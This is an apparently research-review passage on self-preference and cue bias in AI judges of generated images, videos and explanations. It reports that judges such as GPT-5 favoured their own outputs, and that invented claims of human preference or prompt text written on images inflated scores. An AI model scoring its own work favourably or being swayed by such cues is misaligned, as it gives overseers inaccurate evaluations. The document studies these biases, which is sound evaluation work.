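| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 37.51 | 40.57 | 3.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 26.47 | 29.41 | 2.94 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | Google | 29.69 | 32.37 | 2.68 |

Gemini overrated all three generators by about the same amount. It overrated Google's the least, by 0.3 points less than its average for the other two. This is the cleanest comparison because it uses human judgments of quality and doesn't depend on how another VLM behaves.

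The test is still narrow. On individual puzzle types, Gemini's marks differed from human marks by an average of 5.68 points, and these errors partly cancelled out in the totals. Gemini could therefore have favoured Google on mazes and penalised it on Sudoku without changing the result much. Puzzle scores also depend more on whether the answer is correct than on how attractive the image is. A matchstick picture gets 100 if the sum is right and the generator moved exactly the permitted number of sticks, and 0 otherwise.

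### Pictures that the judge helped to plan

Self-preference could also affect a VLM's scores for images that another company's model generated, if the VLM planned them. In an additional VIF-Bench experiment, GPT-5 split each task into two to four steps, and the generator carried them out one at a time, building on its previous image. GPT-5 was also one of the judges.

Planning by GPT-5 raised Nano Banana Pro's average score from GPT-5 and Gemini by 0.44 and lowered GPT-Image-1.5's by 0.07. Scores from Qwen3-VL, which had no part in the planning, rose by 0.24 for Nano Banana Pro and fell by 0.23 for GPT-Image-1.5. The change in the GPT-5 and Gemini average was therefore more favorable than the change in Qwen3-VL's scores, by 0.20 points for Nano Banana Pro and 0.16 for GPT-Image-1.5. If the whole difference came from GPT-5, the difference in its own scores would be about twice as large, since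 they make up half the average.

This is the strongest sign of self-preference in the VIF-Bench data, but it is weak. The difference could come from Gemini instead. Qwen also scored GPT-Image-1.5 much lower on obeying the boxes and arrows when planning was used, while the other two judges' scores changed little, so the difference may only reflect disagreement on that criterion.

A VLM can also approve a picture before a judge scores it. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoIllustrate, a tool that makes diagrams for research papers. A vision model inspects each panel for errors, and the tool redraws any panels that fail. An image generator then restyles the whole figure, and the tool checks it again. If a judge from the same family as the vision model later scored these figures, a related model would already have approved them, and an interaction estimate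 would count the effect of the two models' shared standards as family preference.

### How a bias could escape these checks

Benchmark builders most often defend their judge by showing that the ranking stays the same with a different judge. This rules out only a bias large enough to change the order. In VIF-Bench, Gemini could have added another half point to every Nano Banana score and all eight generators would have kept their places. In the infographic benchmark, Gemini put Nano Banana Pro 27 points ahead of the runner-up, so it would still have ranked first if 25 of those points had come from bias. Stable rankings help a reader who wants to know which generator is best, but they are weak evidence that the judge is unbiased, especially when the generators differ a lot in quality.

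A high correlation with human scores, another common defence of a judge, does not rule out self-preference. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so adding a point to every image does not change it, and a bonus for a single model family lowers it only slightly. Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and correlate with human scores at 0.78, as GPT-5's do in VIF-Bench. If the judge then gave an extra half point to a quarter of the images, regardless of their quality, the correlation would fall to about 0.775, even though half a point is more than the entire interaction in that benchmark.

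Agreement rates have the same weakness, because they don't show whether a judge's errors favour its own family's images. In MDMR-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro matched the majority of five human annotators on 85.3% of checklist questions, and GPT-5.4 on 85.4%. A judge that wrongly answers "yes" about its own family's images and wrongly answers "no" about other images can have the same agreement rate as one whose errors are evenly spread. The human study in MDMR-Bench covered Nano Banana Pro but none of OpenAI's generators, so it couldn't have shown whether GPT-5.4 favours its own family.

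Checklists make self-preference harder to detect. MDMR-Bench uses them because judges from different companies agree more often on yes-or-no questions than on marks out of ten, but this gain in reliability comes partly from removing the questions on which a preference could operate. A judge that favors glossy lighting still has to answer "no" when asked whether a misspelled title is correct. Tang and colleagues deliberately leave aesthetics out, and image quality makes up only a tenth of the overall score in MDMR-Bench. Self-preference is therefore best tested on the few criteria that leave room for taste. On those criteria, the interaction was clearly negative in VIF-Bench and close to zero in MDMR-Bench. None of these benchmarks had the judge choose between two good images side by side, where a slight preference would matter more.

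The interaction estimate cannot detect any taste that the two judges share. VIF-Bench offers some evidence of shared taste. Oshima and colleagues compared quality scores from model judges and from people with the ratings of an aesthetic predictor, a model that rates how attractive a picture looks. The predictor's ratings correlated at 0.68 with GPT-5's scores, 0.64 with Qwen's and 0.55 with Gemini's, but at only 0.50 with people's. A generator whose images suited this taste would score higher with every judge, and only human ratings of the same images would reveal the advantage.

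All these comparisons group models by company, but some judges are probably more closely related to their company's generators than others. Nano Banana Pro's official name is Gemini 3 Pro Image, which suggests a close relationship with Gemini 3 Pro, the main judge in MDMR-Bench. The original Nano Banana is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which shares its name with the Gemini judge in VIF-Bench. If closeness matters, each judge should favor the generator that shares its name more than it favors Google's other generator.

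Compared with GPT judges, both Gemini judges favored their namesake image generators over another Google generator, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference disappears when Qwen3-VL is the comparison judge. Gemini 3 Pro was 3.9 points more lenient than GPT-5.4 on its namesake and 2.8 points more lenient on Nano Banana 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its namesake 0.15 points lower than GPT-5 did, and Nano Banana Pro 0.33 points lower. It scored the same two generators 1.23 and 1.22 points lower than Qwen3-VL did. Gemini 3 Pro's leniency relative to GPT-5.4 was slightly greater for Seedream 5.0 than for its namesake.

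## Score comparisons for visuals made by writing code or mixing text and pictures

When a VLM makes a visual by writing code, the author and the judge can be the same model, which rarely happens with generated images. The judge doesn't see the code, but it can still favour the colours, layout, wording and pacing it chose when writing the code.

### Videos made entirely with code

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents 239 video briefs and one hour for each. The briefs ranged from classroom lessons to a Super Mario-style game level. The agents had a speech tool but no image or video generator, so they wrote code to draw every frame. Three of the nine models also served as judges: Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges received the brief and the video, but not the agent's code, notes or name.

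The test for self-preference used 1,886 videos that all three judges had scored from 1 to 5 on visual quality, aesthetics, content logic and timing. It left out sound, because a Qwen model scored the sound on GPT-5.6 Sol's behalf. The measure is a relative score:

relative score = (judge's average for the agent − judge's average for all videos) − (the same difference, averaged over the other two judges)

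Suppose a judge scores an agent's videos 0.1 below the judge's own overall average, while the other two judges score them 0.3 below theirs. The first judge's relative score for that agent is +0.2. Like the interaction estimate, this score removes the effect of each judge's severity, a step Diao and colleagues call centring. It also removes the effect of the videos' quality, to the extent that the other judges can detect it.

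| Agent | Judge: Gemini 4 Argon | Judge: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.21 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | **+0.03** | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.16 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
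| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.32 | +0.12 | **+0.20** |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.22 | **+0.16** | +0.05 |

Two of the three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.12 to 0.27), favoured their own videos. Argon's preference for its own videos, +0.03, can't be distinguished from zero. Argon rated the two Gemini agents together 0.12 lower, in relative terms, than the rest.

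The table shows no sign that judges favor other models from their own family. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave Argon's videos +0.01, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave GPT-6 Astra's videos +0.06, with an interval that includes zero.

The judges used little of the five-point scale. Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall averages for the best and worst agents were only 0.46 points apart, so a difference of +0.16 is about a third of that range. But when Diao and colleagues re-encoded 30 videos without altering their content, Argon's scores rose by 0.12 on average, so a minor change can produce a shift of about this size.

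The effect on the leaderboard was negligible. Excluding each agent's own model as a judge swapped only the last two agents, GLM and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had been 0.008 points apart. Using only judges from other companies, with an adjustment for leniency, left the order unchanged but cut GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.034 points to 0.018.

### Leniency towards weak work

Most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's +0.16 preference for itself probably reflects a general tendency to score weak agents generously. It also favored GLM by 0.13 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.12, the two agents nearest to it in quality, which leaves only about 0.03 to explain. Its higher scores for itself may even be deserved, since people in a separate blind vote preferred its videos 11 percentage points more often than the three judges did, based on their combined scores.

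GPT-5.6 Sol's +0.20 for its own videos is harder to attribute to leniency toward weak agents, since it gave the other two only +0.03 and +0.05. But the +0.20 is relative to the average of two judges that disagreed sharply. Argon rated GPT-5.6 Sol's videos much lower than the other judges did (−0.32), which lowered that average. The three relative scores imply that GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own videos only about 0.05 higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

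People ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's videos below GLM's, as Argon did, while the other two judges ranked them above. This seems to favour Argon, but 48 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 213 playable videos had no soundtrack. Voters probably marked those videos down for this, whereas the judges weren't supposed to count it in their visual scores. The vote therefore can't show whether Argon was too harsh or the other two judges were too kind.

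The interaction estimate used for generated images gives much the same result. Calculated from the raw marks, it is +0.39 for Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, and +0.12 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. About half of the 0.39 arises because Argon marks weak work more harshly than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Argon marked GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 0.69 lower than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it also marked GLM's 0.46 lower, and the two agents' videos have equal combined scores from the judges. Argon marked its own videos 0.30 lower than GPT-5.6 Sol did, close to the average gap of 0.25 for videos by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek, which are of similar quality. The remaining difference of about 0.2 points comes from the marks for GPT-5.6 Sol's videos, not Argon's.

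### A 30-point gap on illustrated explanations

*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the largest apparent self-preference of any of these studies. Ten models were asked to explain school problems in mathematics, science and geography, alternating paragraphs of text with diagrams. The models drew the diagrams by writing code for Manim, a Python animation library. Gemini 3 Pro marked the explanations on four criteria for the text and four for the visuals, and the geometric mean of the eight scores gave an overall percentage.

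To check for self-preference, Bi and colleagues had GPT-5 re-score 120 explanations covering 20 of the problems. Each problem had one explanation from each of five models and one from a variant of the procedure.

| Explanations by | Gemini 3 Pro's mark | GPT-5's mark | Gemini minus GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.8 | 79.6 | +9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 81.8 | −20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4 | 72.8 | −9.4 |
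| Qwen 3.5-35B | 67.8 | 74.6 | −7.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 81.2 | 78.8 | +2.4 |

Each judge put itself first, and Gemini put GPT-5 last. The interaction is 9.2 − (−20.6), or 29.8 points out of 100.

Bi and colleagues conclude that both judges favour themselves, but Gemini by less than half as much (9.2 points against 20.6), and they give this as a reason for using Gemini. Their comparison doesn't account for how strictly each judge scores. On average, GPT-5 scored the three outside models 4.7 points higher than Gemini did. After correcting for that, the two biases are nearly equal, at about 14 points for Gemini and 16 for GPT-5.

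That correction is also too simple, because GPT-5 used a much narrower range of marks. Gemini's marks for Kimi, Qwen and Claude span 18 points, and GPT-5's span 6. Gemini gave GPT-5's work 61.2. A straight line fitted to the three pairs of marks predicts that GPT-5 would give the same work about 72 if it treated it like any other model's, but it gave itself 81.8. The line predicts 81 for Gemini's explanations, and GPT-5 gave them 79.6. By this method, the remaining gap is about 11 points on GPT-5's narrow scale, nearly all of it from GPT-5's mark for its own work.

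I wouldn't put much weight on a line through three points, but the scores for Claude's explanations support the same conclusion. Gemini scored them about as low as GPT-5's, while GPT-5 scored its own 9 points higher than Claude's. Either GPT-5 overrates its own explanations or Gemini underrates them, and the study had no third judge to settle which. The two judges also agreed only moderately on individual explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.43, so they were applying different criteria.

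### Whether the text or the diagrams carry the gap

Since GPT-5 wrote the paragraphs and the judge could read them, this may be just the self-preference already known in text judges. The published figures don't show whether it is, because they give only the average size of the judges' disagreement on each criterion, not which judge scored higher. On marks out of 5, the disagreement averages 0.82 for the text criteria and 0.74 for the visual ones. It is largest, at 1.15, on whether the diagram matched the problem.

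Gemini's scores on all 230 problems suggest that the text may matter more. Averaged over the four visual criteria, it gave GPT-5 65% and Qwen 3.5-35B, a much smaller model, 59%. On the text criteria, it gave GPT-5 61% and Qwen 82%. Gemini's low scores for GPT-5 therefore came mainly from the text, where the scores GPT-5 gave could differ most from Gemini's.

One possible reason is length. GPT-5 produced about 10,000 tokens per problem, including code, while Gemini produced 37,000 and Qwen 25,000. The first text criterion requires every intermediate step as well as the right answer. If GPT-5 writes tersely and scores terse explanations as complete, it will rate its own text higher on this criterion than Gemini does. This would still be self-preference, but it wouldn't require GPT-5 to recognize its own output.

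### Mixed answers checked against human votes

*OpenING* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, includes answers prepared by people, which the school problems lack. The answers mix text and images, as in travel guides and product designs. In one system, GPT-4o wrote the text and DALL·E 3, another OpenAI model, made the pictures. When GPT-4o scored the answers for how well they matched human preferences, it gave this system's answers a 10 and those prepared by people an average of 9. Zhou and colleagues call this bias, but matching human preferences is only one of seven criteria, and the scores alone can't show whether the 10 was deserved.

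Their head-to-head comparisons are more useful because people judged them too. The table shows how often each source won, in percent. Zhou and colleagues built one of the judges, IntJudge, from a Qwen model and trained it partly on human votes.

| Answers by | People | GPT-4o | IntJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 with Flux | 65.6 | 71.8 | 68.3 |

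GPT-4o overrated its own answers by 7.3 points compared with the human votes, which put them ahead of the answers people had prepared. But it also overrated Gemini's answers by 6.2 points, and IntJudge, which has no connection to OpenAI, overrated GPT-4o's by 6.6. So about one point of the 7.3 looks specific to GPT-4o judging its own work, and the rest seems to reflect a general tendency to overrate answers from strong AI systems.

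### No gap when the target is fixed

A model judging its own output can also show no self-preference. In *InteractScience*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models detailed plans for interactive web pages that demonstrate scientific ideas, such as a weight bouncing on a spring, and had them write the pages. A script then used the sliders and buttons to bring each page to a particular state and took a screenshot. The judge used a checklist to compare the screenshot with a reference picture of the same state from an existing demonstration.

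Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 all judged pages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5's pages scored higher than Gemini's by 2.3 points with Gemini as judge, 2.4 with GPT-5 and 2.0 with Kimi. The interaction between Gemini and GPT-5, which is the difference between their two margins, is 0.1 points. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Pages that didn't respond to the script automatically scored zero under every judge, but the interaction is still about zero when those cases are excluded.

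The judge agreed more closely with experts when it had the checklist. On 30 outputs that experts had scored, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.88 with both the checklist and the reference picture, 0.82 with only the checklist, 0.74 with neither, and 0.38 with only the reference picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that without a checklist, the judge rewards anything that broadly resembles the reference.

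This doesn't show that the checklist removed a bias. For medical answers in text, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that removing the scoring rubric did not weaken self-preference, and concludes that rubric design is a poor way to control it. The plan may matter more than the checklist here, because it specified the page's sections, controls, starting values and drawing methods, which left the models few choices that could show their own style.

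### Wording, layout or shared standards

The raw interactions are about 30% of the scoring range for the school explanations, 10% and 3% for the two pairs of video judges, and 0.1% for the science pages. For generated images, they ranged from about −4% to +1%. The larger interactions could come from wording familiar to the judge, layout habits it shares with the author, or agreement with the author about what counts as correct.

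The overall order is consistent with judges responding to wording, because the school explanations contain whole paragraphs by the author, while the text on the science pages came largely from the plan. The video results don't fit this explanation very well. If the judges were responding to on-screen text and narration, the gap should be widest on content logic, the criterion that depends most on the words. For Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, the interaction is 0.27 on content logic and 0.42 or 0.43 on each of the other three criteria. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 0.15 on content logic, the same as on aesthetics.

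The video data can also test a crude version of the layout account, because each agent used some drawing tools more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol made 55% of its videos with Python libraries that paint pixels directly, compared with 45% for Kimi and 43% for GLM. If GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the look those tools produce, it should have favoured all three agents, but it gave Kimi −0.05 and GLM +0.03. This test would not detect a preference for something more specific, such as its own choice of fonts or spacing.

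Agreement about correctness is the hardest to isolate. The video judges also answered thousands of pass-or-fail questions about whether each video met its brief, and the interactions on those questions are about 5 and 2 points out of 100. So some of the disagreement extends to matters that are supposed to be factual, although a Qwen model answered the sound questions for the GPT-5.6 Sol panel. The science pages, where the reference and checklist settle most of what is correct, show no gap. But the plan that fixed the right answer also fixed much of the wording and layout, so all three accounts predict this result.

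Some apparent favouritism could also come from a judge overlooking a mistake that it already missed when producing the work, as Gemini may have done with its beehive caption. In one of the school explanations, the text correctly solves a problem about an isosceles triangle, but the sides that should be equal are visibly unequal in the diagram. The model that drew it might well miss this again as the judge. None of these studies ran the matched baseline that would distinguish such repeated oversights from favouritism.

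## Tests of whether models recognise their own images and react to labels

A judge could recognise its own company's images by how they look, or from a clue to their source, such as a logo or a name in the prompt. Generators clearly leave a visible signature in their images, but it is much less clear whether VLM judges can recognise it. Apparently nobody has published the direct test, in which a model has to pick out its own image.

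### How well a trained classifier can name the source

Cekinmez, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Guess the Unified Model*, gave the same prompts to five open unified models (BAGEL, Emu3.5, Janus-Pro, MMaDA and Show-o2). They trained a small image classifier to identify which model had made each picture, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Because the prompts were identical, the classifier couldn't rely on differences in the subjects requested.

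| Training images per model | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 500 | 59.8% |
| 3,000 | 93.9% |
| 25,000 | 99.9% |

The signature remains detectable even after heavy changes to the images. The researchers trained a new classifier on each altered set. Accuracy was 98.7% after heavy blurring, 95.2% after adding strong noise, 96.6% after shrinking the images to 64 pixels square, and 85.2% at 32 pixels square. Shuffling the pixels at random, which leaves only the mix of colours, gave 72.7%. Depth maps, which show only how far away things are, gave 83.2%. The models' images therefore differ in colour and in how scenes are arranged, as well as in fine texture.

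Each of these classifiers learned from damaged images, so the results show that the signature survives the damage, but not that a judge trained on clean images could detect it. They still suggest that resizing or compressing images won't make a comparison blind. Passing every picture through the judge's tokeniser, the control proposed earlier for unified models, would probably leave much of the signature in place too.

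Part of the signature depends on the subject. In another experiment, Cekinmez and colleagues added images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Google's Nano Banana, and trained classifiers on 200 images per model from a single subject area. A classifier trained on food images identified which model made 65% of new food images, but only 39% of vehicle images. One trained on vehicle images did so for 24% of food images. Guessing among the seven models would give 14%.

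Separate image generators also leave identifiable traces in their images. In *Could AI Trace and Explain the Origins of AI-Generated Images and Text?*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on photographs and on images from five generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E 3. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). Some of the clues were crude, since Midjourney and DALL-E 3 often produced a painting or a cartoon when given a photograph's caption.

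### How well GPT and Gemini do at the same task

Cekinmez and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. Each received 5,000 images from the five open models, one at a time, and had to reason about the style before choosing the source from a list of the five names. GPT-5.4 was right 28.8% of the time and Gemini 21.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Both reached roughly 50% when the prompt included one labelled example from each of the five models, and five examples from each brought little further improvement.

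The researchers contrast this plateau with the classifier's near-perfect accuracy and conclude that general models are poor at attribution. That is true in practice, but the general models were given at most five examples per model, compared with 25,000 for the classifier. With 100 examples per model, the classifier reached only 36%, although it started with no knowledge of images. GPT-5.4 and Gemini can evidently detect some of the differences between the models. Without examples, they seem to lack information about which look goes with which name.

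GPT-5.4 may recognise ChatGPT's images much better than MMaDA's, because the web has far more labelled examples of them. Its 28.8% could therefore underestimate how well it would recognise images from its own company. The experiment didn't test this, because the only possible answers were the five open models. Neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini judged images from its own company's generator, so the experiment tested attribution rather than self-recognition. The researchers could have tested self-recognition directly with the GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana images they already had for their other experiments.

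Bai and colleagues tested self-recognition directly for text by asking models to name the author, and the models did about as well as chance. The closest equivalent for images comes from Fang and colleagues, who showed GPT-4o five images from each generator, told it which generator had made each one, and asked what set each generator apart. In one description, GPT-4o called DALL-E's output cheerful and cartoon-like, with big eyes and bright colours. Its explanations for DALL-E were the most consistent across batches of images, but less specific than those for the two Stable Diffusion models.

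Fang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o finds it harder to see what is distinctive about images from its own family. But DALL-E's images may have been less distinctive, and the study can't rule this out because only GPT-4o gave explanations. Testing a second model from another company could have shown which was true. GPT-4o was also given the answers from the start and never had to identify an unlabelled image.

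Some studies test VLMs for "self-recognition" in the sense of recognising their own body in a mirror, rather than images they generated. In *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), a model controls a simulated body whose colour it can't see directly. It has to find a mirror, work out the body's colour and walk to the matching cube. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in about 90% of trials and Ministral 3 14B in about 10%. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked models to move a simulated hand to a mark on their own body. None of the 18 models succeeded in more than 17% of attempts, while people succeeded every time.

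Mirror tests depend on linking a reflection to one's own position and movements. A finished image doesn't change when the judge moves, so a model could pass every mirror test and still be unable to recognise images from its company's generator.

### Whether models are better at spotting their own company's fakes

A model that recognises its own company's style might detect that company's fake photographs more easily. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) provides data on this from six VLMs, using 50 real portrait photographs and 50 generated portraits from each of seven image generators. The VLMs had to classify single images as real or generated, and to identify the generated portrait when it was shown with a real photograph.

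In the single-image task, Salamon and colleagues compared accuracy on images from the model's own company with accuracy on all other generated images. They found no significant difference (p = 0.384, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time).

They still describe the idea that models score higher on images from their own company as partly supported, because GPT-5.2 scored 84.3% on portraits from GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 scored 79.9% on those from Google's generator of the same name. But each model did about as well on the other company's portraits, with GPT-5.2 scoring 84.6% and Gemini 2.5 scoring 80.0%.

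The published accuracies can also be used to estimate an interaction. The table averages accuracies over the three GPT models, over the two Gemini models, and over each company's two generators.

| Task | Models | Accuracy on OpenAI's portraits | Accuracy on Google's portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | GPT | 60% | 67% |
| | Gemini | 68% | 64% |
| Side by side with a photograph | GPT | 62% | 70% |
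| | Gemini | 50% | 58% |

For single images, the interaction is −11 points, so on balance the models were worse at detecting their own company's fakes. Much of this comes from GPT-5, which was 17 points less accurate on OpenAI's portraits than on Google's. Without GPT-5, the interaction is −6 points. When the images appeared side by side, the interaction was about zero.

A model can fail to recognise a generated image even when the same company made the image generator. GPT-5 and GPT-4o called a portrait made by GPT-Image-1.5 a real photograph in all five attempts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 recognised it as generated.

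The side-by-side task also produced some results far below chance. When a portrait from Google's Gemini 3 generator appeared next to a photograph, Gemini 2.5 chose the photograph as the fake 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 74% of the time. Both models must have noticed a difference between the images but taken it as a sign that the photograph was fake. A judge that makes this mistake might rate such portraits as more realistic than photographs. This wouldn't be family preference, since GPT-4o made the mistake almost as often as Gemini 2.5.

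None of this rules out self-recognition. The models were asked whether an image was generated, and they could answer from a badly drawn ear without considering which generator made it. A plain portrait also leaves less room for a generator's distinctive style than, say, an illustration of a dragon. But if models easily recognised their own company's images, they would probably have shown some advantage here.

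### Logos, metadata and watermarks

A judge can recognise a generator's images without knowing its style if they carry a mark of their origin. The simplest mark is a visible logo, such as the small four-pointed sparkle in the lower right corner of images from Gemini's website, which any VLM might notice. According to Salamon and colleagues, images requested through Google's programming interface (API) don't have the sparkle, so benchmark builders can avoid the problem by generating images that way.

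Metadata is text stored in the image file alongside the pixels, and it can name the generator. A VLM called through an API normally can't read it, because software converts the file into pixels before the model processes it. An agent with tools is more likely to read it, since it could open the file itself. A file name such as "gpt-image-2_017.png" would also reveal the generator if the testing code copied it into the prompt. Saving the pixels to a new file with a neutral name removes both clues.

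An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID makes small changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. The watermark is meant to survive cropping and compression, though some security researchers have found it more fragile than that. To use it, a judge would need access to the detector or would need to have learned the pattern in training.

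Salamon and colleagues tested whether the SynthID watermark helps Gemini spot generated portraits. They took images from Gemini's website, cropped out the logo, and made a second version of each by lightly redrawing it with another image model, which disrupts the watermark. Gemini's accuracy was 10% lower on the versions that still had the watermark, although it should have been higher if Gemini could read SynthID.

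Salamon and colleagues suggest that adding the watermark may hide some of the flaws by which Gemini recognises a generated image. It is at least as likely that the second image model added flaws of its own, which made the redrawn portraits easier to recognise as generated. Either way, there is no sign that Gemini read the watermark. The result applies to Gemini as they ran it, and a company could give its judge a watermark detector as a tool.

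### Telling the judge which model made the image

The most direct clue is a sentence in the prompt. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) includes this kind of clue in EditJudgeBias, a benchmark of 1,196 edited images. The judge sees the original picture, the instruction and the result, then gives marks from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, for quality, and for preserving the rest of the picture. The researchers then added cues that shouldn't matter and measured how the marks changed.

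Two of the 13 cues are sentences in the prompt. One names the model that made the edit, and the other claims that earlier reviewers rated it very highly. Ten cues alter the picture, for example by brightening it or adding a border, sticker or faint watermark. The last swaps the order of the two edits when the judge compares a pair.

A changed mark is evidence of bias only if the edit is still as good as before. For the ten cues that alter the picture, Huang and colleagues checked this in three ways:

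1. They measured how similar each altered image was to the unaltered one.
2. They asked three VLMs whether the cue had changed the edit, using 110 images per cue. They also showed these VLMs images that had only gone through a JPEG re-save, to count false alarms, and edits that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, to see whether the VLMs would notice.
3. They asked people the same question about 30 images per cue.

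How reliably the second check caught spoiled edits depended on the model and the type of damage. When the researchers completely undid an edit, Gemini 3.5 Flash noticed in 88 of 93 cases. GPT-4o mini noticed in only 3, though it caught 83 of the 93 edits that they blurred. Only one cue, a magnified inset of the edited area, seemed to change the edit itself, and the researchers report it separately.

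These checks cover only the requested edit. A sticker in the corner doesn't undo the removal of a car, but a judge could reasonably mark the picture down for the sticker. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say people would need to rate both versions by the same rubric. The two sentences in the prompt don't have this problem, because they leave the image unchanged.

Marks also vary when nothing important has changed, so each judge needs its own noise floor. The researchers measured it by having the judges mark the images after re-saving them as high-quality JPEGs, and by having them mark 200 unaltered images a second time. The table shows the average absolute change in the quality mark, in points. VIEScore here means GPT-4o using the VIEScore rubric.

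| Judge | Re-saved image | Asked again | Model named | Watermark | Claimed high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| VIEScore | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

For four of the five judges, naming the model changed the quality score by almost exactly as much as re-saving the image did. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-Plus, naming the model had a noticeably larger effect. The average signed effect of naming ranged from −0.13 points for GPT-5.5 to +0.18 for Qwen3.5-Plus.

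The watermark's effect clearly exceeded the noise for Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore. The watermark lowered the quality mark by 0.25 to 0.38 points on average for every judge except Kimi K2.5, which hardly reacted. Oddly, Gemini's marks changed by 1.5 points when the image was just re-saved but by 0.8 when it had a watermark. A watermark is unlikely to make a judge steadier, so something else may have differed between the batches of calls.

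### Why the small effect of a name doesn't settle the matter

The names in EditJudgeBias were mostly unsuited to testing self-preference. They came from the datasets that supplied the edits. One of the main datasets is EBench-18K, which Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe in *LMM4Edit*. Its 17 editing tools include MagicBrush, FlowEdit and MasaCtrl, and none is a judge in the study. A judge may have no bias for or against tools like these. Huang and colleagues also average the effect over all names, so the effect of any one familiar name on a judge would be hard to see.

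The watermark is no better as a test of brand loyalty, because it consists of the words "Reference Image" and names no company.

A closer test would tell GPT-5.5 that GPT-Image-2, or GPT-5.5 itself, had made an image, and then put the same label on a rival model's image. Swapped labels changed GPT-4's judgments on one of the two collections of news summaries, but EditJudgeBias doesn't show whether they would affect a model judging images.

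When the prompt said that earlier reviewers had rated the edit highly, all five judges' average quality marks rose, by 0.41 to 0.62 points. In the paired comparisons, the prompt included an invented claim that 90% of human evaluators had preferred one of the two images. The judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points when the claim favoured the image that people had actually rejected, and rose by 4 to 26 points when it favoured the one they had preferred.

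A made-up claim that the majority prefers an image gives the judge a conclusion to follow, whereas a name influences the verdict only if the judge already associates it with good or bad work. Well-known commercial names could therefore have more effect than those of research tools. The majority result also shows a risk in adding labels to a test, since a label that hints at popularity could change the marks for reasons unrelated to authorship.

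Some judges' verdicts depend so much on image order that any effect of a label would be hard to detect in pairwise comparisons. Swapping the order of the images reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's verdicts, while asking again in the same order reversed only 10.5%.

### When a mark on the image looks like favouritism

Words and marks on an image can also change its score even when they don't identify its maker. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight visual manipulations on 500 DALL-E 3 images, which judges scored for how well they matched their prompts. Writing the whole prompt across the image raised the average score from every judge and for every type of subject. The increase was 4% to 7% for GPT-4.1 but as high as 110% for the older LLaVA-1.5 13B.

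The words "Reference Image", which EditJudgeBias later reused, raised LLaVA-1.5's average scores by 7% to 37%, depending on the subject, but lowered GPT-4o's by up to 8%. Since all the images came from DALL-E 3, the study can't show whether the GPT judges treated OpenAI's images differently from anyone else's.

These differences between judges matter if only one company's images carry a logo. In EditJudgeBias, a sticker covering at most 4% of the picture lowered the average quality mark by 1.41 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 1.06 with GPT-5.5. If only Google's images had such a sticker, the interaction estimate for the two judges would be −0.35 points, even if neither judge recognised the images' source or favoured either company. That is as large as the interaction between GPT-5 and Gemini in VIF-Bench, which also used a ten-point scale.

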